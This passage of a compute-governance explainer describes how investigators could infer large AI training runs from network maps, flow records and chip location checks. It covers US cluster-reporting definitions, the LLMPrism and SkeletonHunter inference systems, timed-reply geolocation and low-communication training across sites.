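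Dividing the model differently does not help much. The developer could put the first half of the layers on one side of the link and the second half on the other, so that only intermediate results cross. In Llama 3.1 405B, these results are 16,384 numbers per token, and Meta's largest batch had 16 million tokens. At two bytes per number, about 520 GB must cross in the forward pass and the same amount must return in the backward pass. At 100 Gbit/s, that takes about 42 seconds in each direction.

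A network path between two groups of machines is therefore not enough to show that they could train a large model together, although the same 100 Gbit/s link may be adequate for a small one. An investigator can choose the smallest model of interest, calculate the bandwidth it needs, and treat groups as separate wherever the capacity between them is lower. The Llama 3 cluster passes this test easily. Each block has 3,072 chips at 400 Gbit/s and an oversubscription ratio of 1:7, so about 176 Tbit/s can leave it, enough to exchange the 810 GB in about 0.04 seconds.

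Two kinds of work need much less bandwidth than this test assumes. Low-communication training exchanges data so rarely that 65 seconds may hardly matter. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts need only an updated copy of the parameters from time to time, so a group that fails the bandwidth test could still contribute a great deal to generating attempts.

People also accept slow links to start a job sooner. In the Microsoft cluster, machines in the same rack communicated over 100 Gbit/s InfiniBand, and traffic between racks used Ethernet. The scheduler first tried to place each job within one rack, but relaxed that rule after a fixed number of failed attempts. Jobs with more than eight chips ran on 2 to 16 servers. Jeon and colleagues found that chips in use were busy only about 52% of the time on average, partly because jobs spread over several servers spent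 longer synchronising. An investigator should therefore not rule out a shared job just because the layout would have made it inefficient.

Simulation can replace some of this rough arithmetic. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that predicts how long each training step will take, given a model, a way of dividing it across a cluster, and the cluster's topology. Across 124 test cases, including both training and inference, its predictions differed from reference measurements by 10% on average. The program also models damaged links. A slow link can stall a whole job if most of the traffic must cross it, but may barely matter elsewhere in the network. An investigator could use the program to check whether a suspected job was practical on a particular network layout, but would have to guess how the developer had divided the model.

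### Legal definitions of a cluster

The 2023 United States executive order used connectivity to define which clusters owners had to report (Federal Register, 2023). It covered any set of machines in a single data centre that was "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of links joins them, even if they have no direct link. Finding such a set corresponds to the third step of the procedure, after removing every link of 100 Gbit/s or less. The owner's report had to include the cluster's total computing power.

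The order does not specify the number format for the 10^20 figure. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but only about 50,500 with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a higher 8-bit speed for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. At that speed, about 25,300 chips would be enough, so the order's wording could describe clusters that differ in size by a factor of four.

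These conditions were interim, and the order required the Department of Commerce to define and update them. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The table compares the two definitions.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
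|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Computing capacity | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, excluding sparse calculations |
| Number format | Not stated | Not stated |

The proposal also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as Nvidia does in its peak figures. Without the sparse figure, the threshold is about 50,500 or 101,000 H100s, depending on the number format. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

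Dropping the single-site condition matters because Si and colleagues report that a training cluster of more than 100,000 chips often needs several data-centre buildings. The order's threshold is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, and the order does not say whether neighbouring buildings count as one data centre. If each building counted separately, an owner could have had more H100s than that on one network without having a reportable cluster.

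The order used the same definition in a planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the department set its own conditions, the order presumed that a model could be useful for malicious cyber activity if the developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this kind. A run of the same size on a smaller cluster, or across two sites, would have fallen outside that presumption. Developers themselves had to report a run above 10^26 operations regardless of the cluster they used.

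Both definitions set a minimum speed for the network but not for the total capacity between large parts of it. Read literally, they would count two halls of 60,000 chips as a single cluster if one 400 Gbit/s cable joined them, even though the 810 GB exchange would take 16 seconds over that cable. They would not count the halls as a single cluster if a thousand cables of exactly 100 Gbit/s joined them, despite a combined capacity of 100 Tbit/s. Raising the threshold to 300 Gbit/s does not solve this problem. A better definition would set a minimum capacity between any two large parts of the cluster, perhaps in proportion to the number of chips in the smaller part.

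The definitions also do not mention partitions. If only the current network settings counted, an owner could divide a reportable cluster into smaller ones in software and rejoin them later. Defining clusters by their physical cabling would prevent this, but it would also treat strictly separated customers as users of one cluster.

The order ceased to apply in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so neither text works as a reporting system today. The department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal as a planned final rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

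### Possible jobs and out-of-date maps

A network map is much more useful for ruling out training jobs than for showing that they happened. Even an investigator who knew that Meta had done one large run on its Llama 3 cluster could not tell from the layout which 16,384 of the roughly 24,000 chips it had used. Identifying those chips requires evidence of traffic, such as flow records.

The map also has to match the period in question, because links fail, providers replace broken servers, and customers add and return machines. Under the Commerce proposal, companies would have reported every three months, but an administrator can change a partition in seconds. Maps from the first and last days of a two-month rental could both show two separate groups, even if an administrator had joined the groups for the seven weeks in between.

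The investigator needs a dated log of changes to the wiring, partitions and optical switches, as well as the network map. The investigator can rule out a shared job between two groups of machines only if the log shows no adequate path between them at any time in the period. If they had such a path for only three days, any job they shared used at most three days of both groups' computation, which may be far below the reporting threshold.

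An outside verifier also has to allow for tampering. The operator could delete an entry from the log or run a cable between machines that the discovery software does not check. Inspectors could trace the cables and count the network ports on a sample of servers, which would make an undeclared link harder to hide. A partition is a network setting that isn't visible in the cabling, so a visit cannot establish which settings were in force the month before.

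## Network traffic: which machines did share a job

A network map shows which machines could have worked together. Flow records can narrow the list to those that did, because a training job sends data between the same chips at every step. LLMPrism, which Jiang and colleagues built at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud to diagnose slow training jobs, identifies these machines from flow records without the customer's help.

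### From flows to jobs

LLMPrism starts from flow records collected at the network's switches. Data centres built for training typically give each chip its own network card (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *SkeletonHunter*), so the addresses in a flow record identify individual chips.

The method groups chips that exchange data, either directly or through other chips. This is the same search that an investigator runs on a network map, but it uses actual transfers instead of cables.

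Grouping chips by their network traffic usually produces groups that are too small, because chips in the same server communicate over internal links that switches don't record. LLMPrism therefore uses the physical layout to join groups that occupy the same servers.

Suppose four servers hold two chips each: server A holds chips 1 and 2, B holds 3 and 4, C holds 5 and 6, and D holds 7 and 8. One job runs on servers A and B, and another on C and D. Each job keeps one copy of its model in each server and splits every layer between the server's two chips. The switches record four pairs of chips exchanging gradients: 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 5 and 7, and 6 and 8.

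| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Before using any flows | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} {7} {8} |
| After merging chips that exchange data | {1, 3} {2, 4} {5, 7} {6, 8} |
| After joining groups on the same servers | {1, 2, 3, 4} {5, 6, 7, 8} |

Chips 1 and 2 exchange more data than any pair in the records, but only the layout shows that they share a job. If a single job had used all four servers, there would also have been flows between 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. Grouping the chips by flows alone would then give {1, 3, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 8}. Each group would have chips in all four servers, so the layout would join the two groups into one job of eight chips.

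Joining groups this way assumes that separate jobs do not share servers. If one job ran on chips 1 and 3 and an unrelated job ran on chips 2 and 4, the records would be identical to those in the table, and the method would wrongly report one job. The provider's allocation records would correct this if the jobs belonged to different customers, but not if one customer ran both. The mistake is probably rare for large jobs. On the Alibaba Cloud platform that Liu and colleagues describe, 83% of containers (isolated packages of a customer's software) used eight network cards, a whole server's worth.

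Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on a production cluster. From one minute of flow records, LLMPrism identified 19 jobs among 2,880 chips.

### From jobs to training steps

Once LLMPrism has found a job, it infers how the developer divided the work, starting by splitting each pair's flows into training steps. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured one chip's traffic while training a 145-billion-parameter model and found that the chip alternated regularly between sending data and computing. Change-point detection, a statistical method for finding when a series of measurements changes behaviour, can locate the boundaries between steps in such a pattern.

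LLMPrism then counts the different flow sizes each pair uses within a step. In pipeline parallelism, the developer cuts each batch into equal micro-batches, so the transfers between stages are all the same size. In data parallelism, chips exchange gradients in chunks of different sizes that cover different parts of the model. Suppose that in the eight-chip job, chips 1 and 3 exchange many transfers of 34 megabytes, while chips 1 and 5 exchange transfers of 12, 50 and 200 megabytes. An investigator would label the first pair as pipeline parallelism and the second as data parallelism.

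The labels also have to be consistent with each other. If chip 1 shares gradients with chip 5, and chip 5 with chip 9, all three hold the same part of the model, so chips 1 and 9 cannot be neighbours in a pipeline. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, LLMPrism labelled every communicating pair correctly, compared with 96% without its correction step.

Tensor parallelism does not appear in the records when it stays inside servers, but an analyst can calculate its degree by dividing the number of chips by the number of pipeline stages and then by the number of model copies. For example, a job with eight chips, two pipeline stages and two copies of the model must split each layer across two chips, because 8 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 2. This works only if the developer used no other form of parallelism.

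The labelled flows give a timeline of each step. Jiang and colleagues report that these timelines are accurate to within 0.3%, or about 0.03 seconds for a 10-second step. An investigator can therefore measure the number and duration of steps in a run far more accurately than most other quantities in compute accounting.

The results come from a seven-page paper in a conference's supplemental volume. Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism on their own platform, where customers wanted their jobs to run fast and had no reason to disguise them. Although each of the five jobs contained many pairs of chips, five is a small sample of the ways developers arrange training. The Llama 3 run was also 16 times as large as any of them. The tests show that the method can work on ordinary commercial training, but not that it would work against a customer trying to defeat it.

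### The same inference from much less data

Liu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba Cloud, solved part of the same problem with a different kind of record. They wanted to check for network failures along the routes that each job used, but could not read the customer's settings or change the software inside the customer's containers. They had the throughput of every network card, averaged over each second, which shows how much data a card sent but not where it went.

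Cards in the same position in different copies of the model are busy at the same times, because each copy does the same work on different examples. The SkeletonHunter system uses a short-time Fourier transform to convert each card's readings into a profile of the rhythms they contain, then groups cards with similar profiles. It favors groups of equal size, requires the group size to divide evenly into the number of cards, and never puts two cards from one server in the same group. Each group contains one card from each copy, so if 512 cards fall into groups of eight, the model has eight copies of 64 cards each. Small delays between otherwise similar rhythms give the order of the pipeline stages, since the first stage reaches each burst before the second.

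SkeletonHunter shows that a provider can infer a job's internal arrangement without flow records. It cannot replace LLMPrism's first step, because Alibaba Cloud already knows which containers belong to each job. The platform has more than 40,000 chips, and SkeletonHunter monitors about 2,000 jobs at any time.

Liu and colleagues report that their system detected network failures with 98.2% precision (the share of alarms that were real) and 99.3% recall (the share of real failures it found). These figures do not measure how often the inferred groups were right, but they are weak indirect evidence of accuracy, because the system tests only the routes it has inferred, and badly wrong groups would have left failures unnoticed until customers complained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inference can fail when a customer is only debugging or uses a form of parallelism that the system does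 not cover.

Both systems depend on the regularity of training traffic. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) used this regularity to find faulty links. Within a job, the same machines exchange the same amounts of data in every all-reduce, so each switch can predict how much data should arrive at each of its ports. In simulation, a link that corrupted 1.5% of its traffic could be detected from the change in volume. That sensitivity required the training software to tag its packets with the step number, which ordinary flow records don't include.

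ByteDance instead collected its records inside the training software. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) modifies the library that chips use to exchange data, so that it logs the name, size and progress of each operation and an identifier for the group of chips involved. An investigator with these logs would not have to infer the groups. However, a cloud customer controls that library and could remove the logging or change what it writes, which the customer could not do with the provider's switches.

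### How detailed the records must be

Many data centres keep only a running count of the bytes that pass through each switch port. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a Japanese training cluster, shows how little one can learn about individual jobs from these counts. During one measured job, six nodes in the same block were running another job, and the block's counters combined the traffic of both. A second job spread across two blocks, but counters were available for only one of them.

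The interval between readings also matters. The cluster recorded its counters every 60 seconds, which smooths away bursts shorter than a second. It would also hide the training steps, since a rhythm shows up only with at least two readings per cycle. Alibaba's one-second readings are frequent enough to show the training rounds on its platform, which typically take about 30 seconds, but they still understate the peaks. Liu and colleagues plotted bursts of up to 15 gigabits per second and note that the true peaks came close to the card's full speed. Newer switches can record much finer detail. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes microsecond-scale histograms, which show changes within a single exchange that ordinary polling misses.

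The leaf switch connected to the sending chip is a better place to collect records than a spine switch, because it handles every packet of a transfer. Many training networks now spread a transfer's packets over all the available routes, a technique called packet spraying. In the network that Krebs and colleagues simulated, which had 16 spine switches, each spine would carry a sixteenth of a transfer, so records from one spine would understate the transfer's size by a factor of 16.

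Even there, one operation can appear as several flows. Deng and colleagues explain that the communication library divides each operation among several channels, which may use different network cards and routes. The investigator has to add up these flows before comparing their total volume with the size of a model.

### What traffic says about model size

Li and colleagues showed that the network traffic of dense language models can be calculated from the model's design and how the developer divides the work. For three models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, the calculated traffic volumes closely matched the measured ones. An investigator can use the same calculation in reverse to infer the design and the division of work from measured traffic.

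The most common form of all-reduce uses a ring, in which each worker sends data only to the next one. Suppose N workers each hold S bytes of gradients and cut them into N equal pieces. For N − 1 rounds, each worker passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Each worker then has the finished total for one piece. For another N − 1 rounds, the workers pass the finished pieces along until everyone has all of them. Each worker sends 2(N − 1) pieces of S/N bytes, so the volume it sends is

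V = 2(N − 1)/N × S

Four workers with 8 GB of gradients each send six pieces of 2 GB, or 12 GB in total. With many workers, V approaches 2S. Since S is the number of parameters P multiplied by the bytes per number b, the model size follows:

P = V × N / (2(N − 1) × b)

When developers also use tensor and pipeline parallelism, each chip exchanges gradients for only its own share of the model, so the investigator has to multiply P by the number of shares. Llama 3.1 405B's main configuration had 128 copies of the model, each split across 128 chips, so each chip held about 3.2 billion parameters. With 16-bit gradients and a ring all-reduce, each chip would send about 12.6 GB per step.

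Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Life of a Token* that network traffic depends on the parallelism, the method of exchange and the topology, as well as the size of the gradients. This matters for the table, where an investigator has measured 12.6 GB per chip per step and knows that each copy occupies 128 chips, but does not know what the chips were exchanging.

| Exchange in each step | Bytes sent per parameter | Inferred model size |
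|---|---|---|
| All-reduce of 8-bit gradients | 2 | 810 billion |
| All-reduce of 16-bit gradients | 4 | 405 billion |
| Sharded: 32-bit gradients, 16-bit parameters | 6 | 270 billion |
| All-reduce of 32-bit gradients | 8 | 203 billion |

The same traffic reading is consistent with models that differ in size by a factor of four. Sharding, in the third row, means that each chip stores only part of its share and fetches the rest from other chips when needed. The chips gather parameters before they compute (an all-gather), then sum the gradients, with each chip keeping only the totals for its own part (a reduce-scatter). These are the two halves of a ring all-reduce done at different times, and the developer can use a different number format for each. If the chips gather the parameters again for the backward pass, the total rises to 8 bytes per parameter, the same as in the last row.

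Sharding is fairly common. According to *NIXT* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring collective communication, reduce-scatter made up 58.5% of the communication volume and all-gather 41.2% when a 340-billion-parameter model ran on 2,048 chips. All-reduce and broadcast accounted for less than 0.4%. An investigator who can time the exchanges may be able to tell all-gather from reduce-scatter, because chips gather parameters before computing and sum gradients afterwards. If the gradient exchange is twice as large as the parameter exchange, a reasonable guess is that the gradients are 32-bit and the parameters 16-bit.

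Other choices make the calculation even less accurate. Some compression methods send only the largest gradients, so the traffic volume no longer follows the number of parameters. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small part of the model, so the traffic reflects only the size of that part. A switch that adds up the gradients itself can cut the data each worker sends by about half.

Workers can exchange gradients through a tree instead of a ring, passing them up to a root and the totals back down. Workers in the middle of the tree then send more than those at its ends, so a reading from a single worker is misleading. The whole group still sends 2(N − 1) × S bytes, the same as on a ring, because a tree of N workers has N − 1 links and each carries S bytes in each direction.

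Adding up the whole group's traffic works only if the investigator can see every link. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a proposal for reducing congestion between jobs, points out that this kind of exchange produces one flow into a rack and one out of it, however many workers the rack holds. If eight workers share a rack, seven of their eight transfers stay inside it. For an investigator who sees only the traffic between racks, the volume leaving the rack goes into the formula undivided. Dividing it by eight would underestimate the model's size by a factor of eight.

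### From model size to training compute

Traffic can also give a rough estimate of a run's compute, through the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. The number of training tokens, D, is the tokens per step multiplied by the number of steps, which comes from the timeline.

Pipeline traffic helps with the tokens. For each token, one stage sends the next a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. If X is the number of bytes that cross from one stage to the next during the forward passes of one step, then with 16-bit numbers

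tokens per step = X / (2 × width)

The width is unknown, but an investigator can estimate it from the model size. A standard approximation for dense language models puts the number of parameters at 12 × layers × width², so assuming a typical ratio of width to layers is enough to solve for the width. The estimated width is proportional to the cube root of that ratio, so doubling the ratio raises the width by only 26%. If the investigator assumes a model twice as large as the real one, the estimated width rises and the token estimate falls, so the compute estimate is about 1.6 times the true value rather than double.

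A worse error can come from duplicate data. Depending on the software, the eight tensor-parallel chips in a server may each send an eighth of the intermediate results, or each send an identical full copy. A wrong guess makes the estimated token count eight times too high or too low. The upper limit from chip-hours provides a check. If a run actually used 35% of peak, an estimate eight times too high would put it at 280%, which is impossible. An estimate eight times too low would put it at about 4%, which is possible but would be unusual given how expensive the chips are.

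Mixture-of-experts models need a different calculation. Gradient traffic reflects all the parameters the developer is training, but each token uses only some of them, so the formula would overstate the compute, perhaps several times over. An observer can, however, recognize these models from their traffic. Li and colleagues found that chips exchange tokens four times in each expert layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The amounts vary with the text, but the second exchange reverses the first, and the backward pass repeats the same two exchanges.

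Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism on grouping, labels and timing, but not on model size or compute. These estimates therefore rest on arithmetic and would need testing on runs with published figures. A provider that trusted them would also learn details of a model that its customer may regard as trade secrets.

### Where the grouping fails

One false link is enough to make two jobs look like one. Most clusters have storage servers that many customers' machines use. If the investigator treated a storage server as part of a job, every machine that read from it would be grouped together. The investigator can avoid this by counting only traffic between chips' network cards. This is easier on clusters with a separate network for traffic between chips, which Krebs and colleagues treat as standard for large-scale training.

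Monitoring systems create false links too. Some tools test routes between all the machines in a data centre, and their messages would make all those machines appear to share a job. SkeletonHunter tests only within a job, sending about 2,600 messages per round for a job that uses 2,048 network cards. Test messages are tiny, so ignoring flows below a minimum size removes most of them.

A long window of traffic records can merge two jobs if one ends and the other starts on some of the same machines. On Alibaba's platform, about half of the containers in jobs of up to 256 containers ran for less than an hour. A short window can make one job look like several. One minute covers several steps of ordinary training, but in low-communication training, groups of chips might exchange data for 65 seconds once an hour, so only two or three of the sixty one-minute windows would show any connection between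 them. An investigator can reduce both errors by grouping the machines separately for each minute and then comparing the results over days.

In a reinforcement learning run, some chips generate attempts and others train the model. Flow records can place both sets in one group because parameters pass between them. Both belong to the same run, but counting them all as training chips would give roughly five to six times the actual number, based on the ratios reported for the Beam model.

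A group of communicating chips may not be training a model. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) describes all-reduce and pipeline transfers among chips that were only answering requests. According to *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025), all-reduce dominates in training, fine-tuning and inference, though transfers are much larger when the chips are updating the model's weights. The grouping step would correctly identify a set of chips that serves users, but distinguishing it from a training job would require further evidence.

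The share of a job's traffic that bypasses the switches varies widely. In the 340-billion-parameter job in *NIXT*, 29.6% of the bytes stayed on the fast internal links. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic, so nearly all of the traffic would be missing from switch records if each tensor-parallel group stayed within a server. Much of the difference probably comes from how many tokens each copy processed per step, since tensor-parallel traffic grows with the number of tokens and gradient traffic does not.

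LLMPrism can tolerate this gap if it has data on which chips share a server. Grouping chips correctly is harder when a rack connects 72 of them in a single fast domain. Joining groups by rack would merge two jobs that share one rack and also extend into the same neighbouring racks. An outside verifier could not easily measure traffic inside the rack directly instead. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual chips. They consider it more practical to tap the connections between servers, though less is visible there.

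A job that fits inside one rack could escape notice, but it would be small. Even if each of the rack's 72 chips were five times as fast as an H100, together they could perform only about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days at their 16-bit peak, less than a fifth of the European threshold.

For a regulator, wrongly splitting a job is usually worse than wrongly merging two. Splitting lowers the upper limit on what a single run could have computed, so a reportable run could look like several small ones. Merging raises that limit and may trigger an unnecessary inquiry. An investigator who wants to rule out a large run should therefore remove doubtful links between machines only when there is evidence that they come from storage, monitoring or another shared service.

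## Locating a run within one site or across several

Flow records identify the network cards that took part in a job, and a provider can usually look up where those cards are with a routine database search, even if there are thousands of them. The port list of the first switch in a record shows which cable the data arrived on, the cabling plan shows which server is at the other end, and the rack inventory gives that server's serial number, rack and building.

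Like the network map, the inventory has to match the dates of the run. An outside verifier also has to consider that the operator may want to hide chips or claim chips that have already been removed from the building.

### Inspecting the racks

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check an inventory for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. The operator sends a rack map and a list of serial numbers in advance, and the inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list. A small sample can reveal a large shortfall. If 200 of 2,000 declared chips are missing, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 20 are missing, the inspectors have to check about 300 for the same chance.

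The bureau's own records can't replace the operator's list, because licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what a site holds today.

Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing equipment during inspections. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. A stronger but slower test is to power on a chip and verify its identity with a cryptographic key.

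Live video costs less than a visit, but an operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI. Inspectors could also pick chips by serial number and require the owner to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to cause very little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 chips, the yearly replacement rate was about 0.45%.

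Each of these checks shows where a chip was on a particular day. Locating a two-month run takes repeated checks or a method that works while the chips are running.

### Timed replies from known servers

One such method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark records the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

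maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond (ms) places the chip within about 100 km of the landmark. A circle of that radius covers over 31,000 square kilometres and may contain many data centres. Timed replies can establish the region, but finding the building takes an inventory or a visit.

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum. Suppose a chip is 300 km away, but the cable to it is 420 km long. The round trip takes 4.2 ms, and network queues and processing at the chip add 0.8 ms. The landmark records 5 ms, which correctly but imprecisely places the chip within 500 km. Queueing delays vary, so the landmark can send many messages and use the fastest reply.

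*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining delays from several landmarks to narrow the region where a chip could be. If two landmarks are 600 km apart and receive replies in 4 ms and 3 ms, the chip must be within 400 km of the first and 300 km of the second. The region that satisfies both limits is 100 km across at its widest and about 355 km long.

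Many systems for locating internet users use delays to estimate the likely distance, not just the maximum. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) reports that internet delays correlate strongly with distance, despite roundabout routes and congestion, and that some techniques are accurate to a few hundred metres. These estimates are easier to manipulate than the maximum distance. If a verifier assumes that cables are usually twice as long as the straight line, it will estimate that a chip replying in 4 ms is 200 km away, but a chip on a direct fibre could be 400 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn about such fast private links, and about deliberate detours that make a chip seem further away.

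Neither a detour nor a direct fibre link can make a distant chip pass a strict time limit based on signal speed. A detour only slows the reply, and signals in fibre travel only about 200 km per millisecond. Microwave links allow a greater distance because radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 1 ms could be up to 150 km away instead of 100 km. A sensible rule would therefore require each chip to reply quickly to a landmark near its declared site, and would treat a slow reply as a failed test rather than as evidence of some other location.

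The test also depends on keeping the chip's key secret. Someone with a copy of the key could put a computer beside the landmark to answer immediately for a chip overseas. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each random number to the chip and wait for the signature, so the reply would arrive too late. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protection of the key the main security problem for this method. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) discusses identifying chips by characteristics of the hardware itself instead of a key. The landmarks need protection too, since anyone who controls one can falsify its timings.

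### Location checks in 2026

Researchers have built only a rudimentary version of the timing test, for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The test cannot detect chips diverted during shipping or storage, because a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected.

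Nvidia has moved faster with its own software. In December 2025, it announced an optional monitoring tool for customers, later called Fleet Intelligence. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, noted that the tool was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. By November 2026, Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

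TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly as many as in one of the large Meta clusters that Si and colleagues describe. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained how it will verify locations during government audits. The method matters because an operator who controls a server could falsify a location reported by its software, but would find it much harder to falsify a signed reply that arrives within 1 ms. Fleet Intelligence can check a chip's identity cryptographically only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the H100.

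The US Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including timed replies and periodic audits, and give it up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could move equipment before the inspectors arrive.

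The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

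All of these measures aim to stop smuggling, so for most purposes they only need to establish which country a chip is in. They don't show who is using it. A company can rent chips abroad and train on them remotely, and an investigator would need customer records to find that out.

### Runs that span several sites

A training run may use chips at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models that OpenAI and Google trained across several data centres, though neither company has published the distances between them. The paper proposes the term "distributed training" for runs in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, and "decentralised training" for runs in which many contributors supply chips without a central coordinator.

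The main reason to use several sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one location. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged a network of 23 large data centres, with 4,800 km of fibre and a total demand of 10 gigawatts, to be technically feasible. The sites would average over 400 megawatts each, so satellite images and grid records would reveal them regardless of their network traffic.

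Neighbouring buildings can share one training network, as Meta's do. For longer distances, Kryś and colleagues point to "dark fibre", cable already in the ground but unused. Distance is a minor problem, because a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes only 10 ms, while a training step may take several seconds. Bandwidth matters far more. If two sites exchanged full 16-bit gradients for Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB) after every 6-second step, each would have to send an average of more than 1 terabit per second throughout the run.

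That traffic would stand out to anyone with access to the equipment at either end. Data centres also exchange backups and stored files, but those transfers are unlikely to repeat every six seconds for two months. The volume sent from one site should match the volume that arrives at the other, and an investigator can use the far-end address to decide where to look next. The owner of the fibre may know much less, because a company that leases dark fibre usually attaches its own transmission equipment. The owner then knows the route and end points from the contract but does not measure the traffic.

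### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training removes most of this traffic. In the DiLoCo method, each site holds a complete copy of the model.

1. Every site starts from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps. Chips within the site exchange gradients as usual, but the sites do not contact each other.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, sums up everything the site learned in that round.
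4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients through an all-reduce.
5. Every site uses the average to update the starting parameters, and the next round begins.

In the simplest form, with N sites,

w_new = w_old − η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

where Δ₁ to Δ_N are the pseudo-gradients and η is a step size. Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0, and two sites move it to 4.6 and 4.8. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.3. If η is 1, the new value is 4.7, the average of the two sites' results. This version is called local SGD and is older than DiLoCo.

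A slow link is tolerable if the sites exchange data infrequently. The 810 GB exchange takes 65 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which is far too slow to repeat after every 10-second step. If the sites exchange data once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 65, so the exchange takes about 1.3% of the time. An investigator would see a burst of traffic about every 84 minutes, and the average rate over the whole cycle would be only about 1.3 gigabits per second.

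Later versions of DiLoCo make the synchronisation burst less distinctive. Streaming DiLoCo synchronises one part of the model at a time while training continues, which spreads out the traffic. Decoupled DiLoCo, published in 2026, lets sites work at different speeds and continues when some of them fail. Compression reduces the volume of traffic further. A site can send an approximate pseudo-gradient, record what it left out, and add that to the next one.

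If Llama 3.1 405B were trained across two sites, exchanging data only once every 500 steps would cut what each site sends from almost a million terabytes to about 1,900. If compression by a factor of 146 worked as well for this model as it did in the largest published run, each site would send about 13 terabytes, less than a quarter of the size of the training text. Data-transfer bills would then be almost no help in detecting the run.

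### The largest documented runs

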